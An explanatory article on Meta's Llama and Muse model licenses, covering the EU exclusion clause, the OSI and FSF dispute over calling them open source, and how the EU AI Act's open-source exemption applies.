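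The exclusion began with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the first Llama release with multimodal models, and Meta's *Use Policy* for that version has the same wording as the one for Llama 4. Its effect has changed a lot, however:

- Llama 3.2 included both text-only and multimodal models, so Europeans could still use some of them.
- Llama 3.3 handles only text, so the clause has nothing to apply to.
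- The Llama 4 models are all multimodal, so the clause covers the whole release. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reported this three days after the launch.

Neither the policy nor the FAQ gives a reason for the exclusion. In July 2024, Meta had told the news site Axios that it would not release its multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The clause only partly fits this explanation. It prevents Meta from having licensees in the EU, but Europeans can still use the models because the clause exempts end users of products that contain them. For example, a company based in the United States can build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in France.

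Meta's FAQ works through the case of somebody who lives in the EU but is employed directly by a company based elsewhere. Take an engineer in Lisbon who works for a company in Toronto:

- At work, she may use Llama 4, because the license belongs to the company and extends to what she does for it.
- In the evening, she may not run the same model for a project of her own, because she is domiciled in the EU.
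- She may use a photo app that contains Llama 4 at any time, because she is then an end user.

Meta allows a company based outside the EU to have developers in its EU office work with the models, but it does not allow an affiliate based in the EU to take part in developing or distributing them. If the Toronto company turned its Lisbon office into a Portuguese subsidiary, the engineer might therefore have to stop working with the models, even if her job stayed the same.

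The policy is less clear about a Lisbon startup that pays an American hosting company for access to Llama 4 and builds its own app on top. The startup might count as an end user because it is a customer of a service that contains the model, but it would also be doing what developers do. The policy doesn't define "end user", so a careful startup would ask Meta first or choose another model, such as Meta's own Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face describes as multimodal and whose Apache 2.0 license has no European exclusion.

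## The argument over the words "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* in July 2023, the month Llama 2 came out. OSI was pleased that Meta was making powerful AI easier to get, but accused it of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". OSI had asked Meta to correct the description.

### OSI's objection

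OSI argued that the user threshold fails point 5 of its Open Source Definition because it restricts commercial use for some companies, and that the acceptable use policy fails point 6 because it restricts what people may do with the model. OSI objected only to calling Llama open source, not to Meta's wish to keep competitors from using it.

Others made the same objection to the threshold. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told the news site The Register that the threshold makes the license "non-free and not open source" (*Metas Llama 2 is not open source*, 2023). In the same article, the licensing expert Stephen O'Grady compared Llama with the open source operating system Linux: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

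OSI also explained that it doesn't allow lists of forbidden uses because nobody knows in advance what a program will be good for. Such a list will probably block some good uses along with the bad ones. The Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. OSI thought Meta's policy might block valuable work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure.

This argument is convincing for bans on whole subjects, such as the one that might keep a hospital pharmacy from tracking its morphine with Llama. It is much weaker for fraud or child exploitation, where nobody expects to discover a good use later. OSI also objects to rules against illegal uses because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Under Meta's policy, a dissident who used Llama to write a leaflet that her government had banned would break her license as well as the law. Meta would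 be unlikely to act against her, but an open source license wouldn't allow it to.

### The Free Software Foundation's review and OSI's second statement

In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation reviewed the Llama 3.1 license and told people not to use it, "nor any software released under it". According to Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), the foundation objected that the license gives Meta powers that only elected governments should exercise, through legislation. It also complained that Meta had applied the license to a machine learning model without addressing the software freedom problems such models raise.

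One Slashdot reader defended the use policy as a way for Meta to show that it never authorized harassment carried out with Llama. The reader argued that a victim would rather sue Meta, which has money, than the harasser. Another reader replied that the license already requires users to obey the law and indemnify Meta. The defense still has some merit, because an indemnity from a harasser with no money is worthless. But Meta's reasons for the restrictions make no difference under either organization's definition.

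The Open Source Initiative (OSI) endorsed the review in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, its 2025 statement on the Llama 3 models. OSI found that the license fails freedom 0 (the freedom to use a program for any purpose) and points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. It added that there was "no need to bring up" its newer Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) to reach this verdict. Some critics of OSAID had tied their complaints about it to the dispute over Llama, and OSI answered that it had objected to Meta's wording before OSAID existed.

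The Open Source Initiative is right that Llama is not open source, but it got two details wrong. It wrote that the newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union from using the model", but the clause covers only multimodal models and exempts end users. Meta introduced the clause with Llama 3.2, so it is not in the Llama 3.1 license that the Free Software Foundation reviewed.

OSI exaggerated, but its charge of discrimination holds without the exaggeration. Refusing a license to a developer because she lives in Lisbon discriminates against a person, even if her neighbor can use an app that contains the same model.

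Meta had dropped the ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, although OSI also wrote that all the restrictions from the earlier licenses remained. The user threshold and the use policy did remain, and either is enough for the license to fail OSI's definition of open source.

### Meta's defense

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the company's fullest case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He compared Llama with Linux, which overtook the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies, and expected AI to develop similarly. He argued that developers want to train and adapt their own models, protect their data, run models cheaply and avoid depending on a single supplier. He also wrote that releasing models would not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business.

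Most of these benefits come from having the weights. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines with Llama just as well as with a model under Apache 2.0. Independence from a supplier depends more on the license, because Meta can refuse to license Llama to the largest companies and can end anyone's license for a breach. The essay is therefore a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for calling Llama open source. The comparison with Linux counts against the label, because Linux became widespread under a license with no user threshold or list of forbidden uses.

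Meta answered OSI more directly in October 2024, when OSAID came out. A spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition," as quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). They added that older definitions don't cover the complexities of today's AI models, and that Meta would keep working with OSI and other groups.

This is a reasonable reply to OSAID's requirements for training code and information about data. People who agree on what "open source" means for software still disagree about which parts of a model its developers must release, and OSI took about two years to settle on an answer.

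But the reply doesn't address the objection to the license. Suppose Meta released a calendar app, with its full source code, under the Llama license. The app would have no weights or training data, so it would raise none of the complexities of AI. The license would still fail points 5 and 6, because Meta could refuse the app to its largest competitors and forbid armies to use it. OSI's complaint about Llama concerns ordinary license terms, which the definition for ordinary software covers.

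Meta could make a better argument from usage. Many people now call any downloadable model open source, and words change their meaning. For example, Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, described Meta as a longtime proponent of "open-sourcing its AI models", which can only mean models like Llama. If this usage becomes standard, Meta's label will be correct in everyday English. For now, a developer who knows the term from software will expect to use Llama for anything without asking permission, and that expectation could get her employer into trouble.

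Several people welcomed the release but rejected the label. EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind the Pythia models, applauded Llama 2 for having Meta's "most permissive license yet" but was "extremely sad" that Meta kept spreading misinformation about it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023). EleutherAI releases its own models, so it has an interest in who gets to use the term, but it had no obvious reason to praise Meta if its aim was to attack a rival.

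*If it's not fully closed ML, it's open*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, called Llama 2 "a victory for the open-source movement" but "not technically open-source". It placed the Llama models at "downloadable", the fifth of six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. Such a scale fits Meta's point that openness in AI is complicated, but it measures how much people can access, so a model could have the same level under Apache 2.0 or Meta's own license.

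### What the label decides in law

OSI can't stop others from calling a product open source, as Axios pointed out. The label also doesn't give licensees any extra rights. An electric company that used Llama to run its grid would have a hard time defending itself by citing the words "open source" on Meta's website, because the license it accepted forbids that use.

The term matters more in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. It exempts developers from some of these duties if they release a model under a free and open source license and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* described Meta as trying to define open source AI on its own terms while possibly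 exploiting regulatory loopholes. (Open washing is the critics' term for marketing something as open source when its license is not.)

The European Commission (2025) explained how it applies the exemption in guidelines from July 2025. A developer that qualifies does not have to:

- write technical documentation for regulators and keep it up to date
- prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own products
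- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

The provider of an open source model must still have a policy for following EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. The Commission reasons that an open source license doesn't necessarily reveal much about copyright compliance or the training content.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whatever their license. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can try to show otherwise. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That model would presumably not qualify for the exemption even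 if Meta released it under Apache 2.0.

For smaller models, the license decides. The Commission looks at the actual terms, so Meta gains nothing by calling a model open source. Its standard overlaps with OSI's but is more lenient about forbidden uses:

| Term in Meta's license | Under OSI's definition | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| User threshold | Fails point 5 | Disqualifies the license |
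| Forbidden uses | Fail point 6 | Allowed if they address a significant risk, are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users |
| No license for Europeans | Fails point 5 | Probably disqualifies the license, since anyone interested must be able to get the model |

The Commission gives, as an example of a disqualifying threshold, a requirement for additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number". This matches Llama's license so closely that the Commission very likely had Meta in mind.

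Some of Meta's use restrictions would probably be acceptable under the AI Act, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, which addresses an obvious danger to the public. A ban on anything related to controlled substances is harder to call proportionate, because it could also cover a hospital pharmacy. If Meta removed the user threshold and the European clause and kept only narrow safety rules, the license could count as open source under the AI Act but still not meet OSI's definition.

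The European clause doesn't seem to free Meta from the Act entirely. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility for a model that reaches the EU inside somebody else's product only if it has clearly ruled out such use. Meta does the opposite by exempting end users in the EU from the clause.

The exemption is of limited value to Meta, which already has an Irish subsidiary that could represent it and can afford to write documentation. The duties began to apply in August 2025, four months after Llama 4 came out, so they matter mostly for Meta's newer models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

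### Meta's wording in 2026

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed. On August 10, Zuckerberg published another long essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026), promising that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The word "resume" implies that the Llama models had been open source.

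The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* counted at least 16 uses of "open source" in Zuckerberg's essay. He never used "open-weight". In a few places he used "open source" in its older sense, as when he argued that widely used open source systems are more secure because more people can find their flaws. Elsewhere he applied the term to AI models in general, including foreign ones, without considering their licenses.

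Zuckerberg also defended distillation as part of how the open source ecosystem works. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". By this account, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses had broken with open source practice in a third way, by banning the use of outputs to improve other language models.

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day under Apache 2.0, which meets points 5 and 6. Glimmer also appears to meet the AI Act's conditions on licensing. It has 30 billion parameters, so by the same rough estimate it would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 56 trillion tokens. It therefore probably falls below the limit for systemic risk too.

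However, Meta has not released enough for others to rebuild Glimmer. The training data and code are missing, and Hugging Face explained that Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger Muse model. Even with the training code and a full description of the data, outside developers would need the larger model's outputs to repeat the distillation, and Meta had not released that model's weights at the time. Glimmer therefore does not meet OSAID, but calling it open source is fair if the speaker means the license, as people usually do with software.

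Meta was more careful with its wording when it announced Muse Spark Open in October. It called the model "open-weight" and used "open-source" only for another developer's app that it had used in a demonstration. This wording is consistent with OSI's objections, because the Muse Model License's rule for hosting companies and ban on military use would make it fail on the same two points as Llama's license.

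It is too early to call this change settled. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that day that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He was explaining why Meta had released Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. His wording suggests that he still thinks of releasing weights as open-sourcing a model.

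Constantin also wrote that the AI Act's exemption is built around this split between a weaker open model and a stronger closed one. That is true of the Act's limit for systemic risk, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission lists "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases" among the terms that disqualify a license, and the rule for hosting companies is such a requirement. Of Meta's two open-weights Muse models, only Glimmer has a license that fits the exemption.
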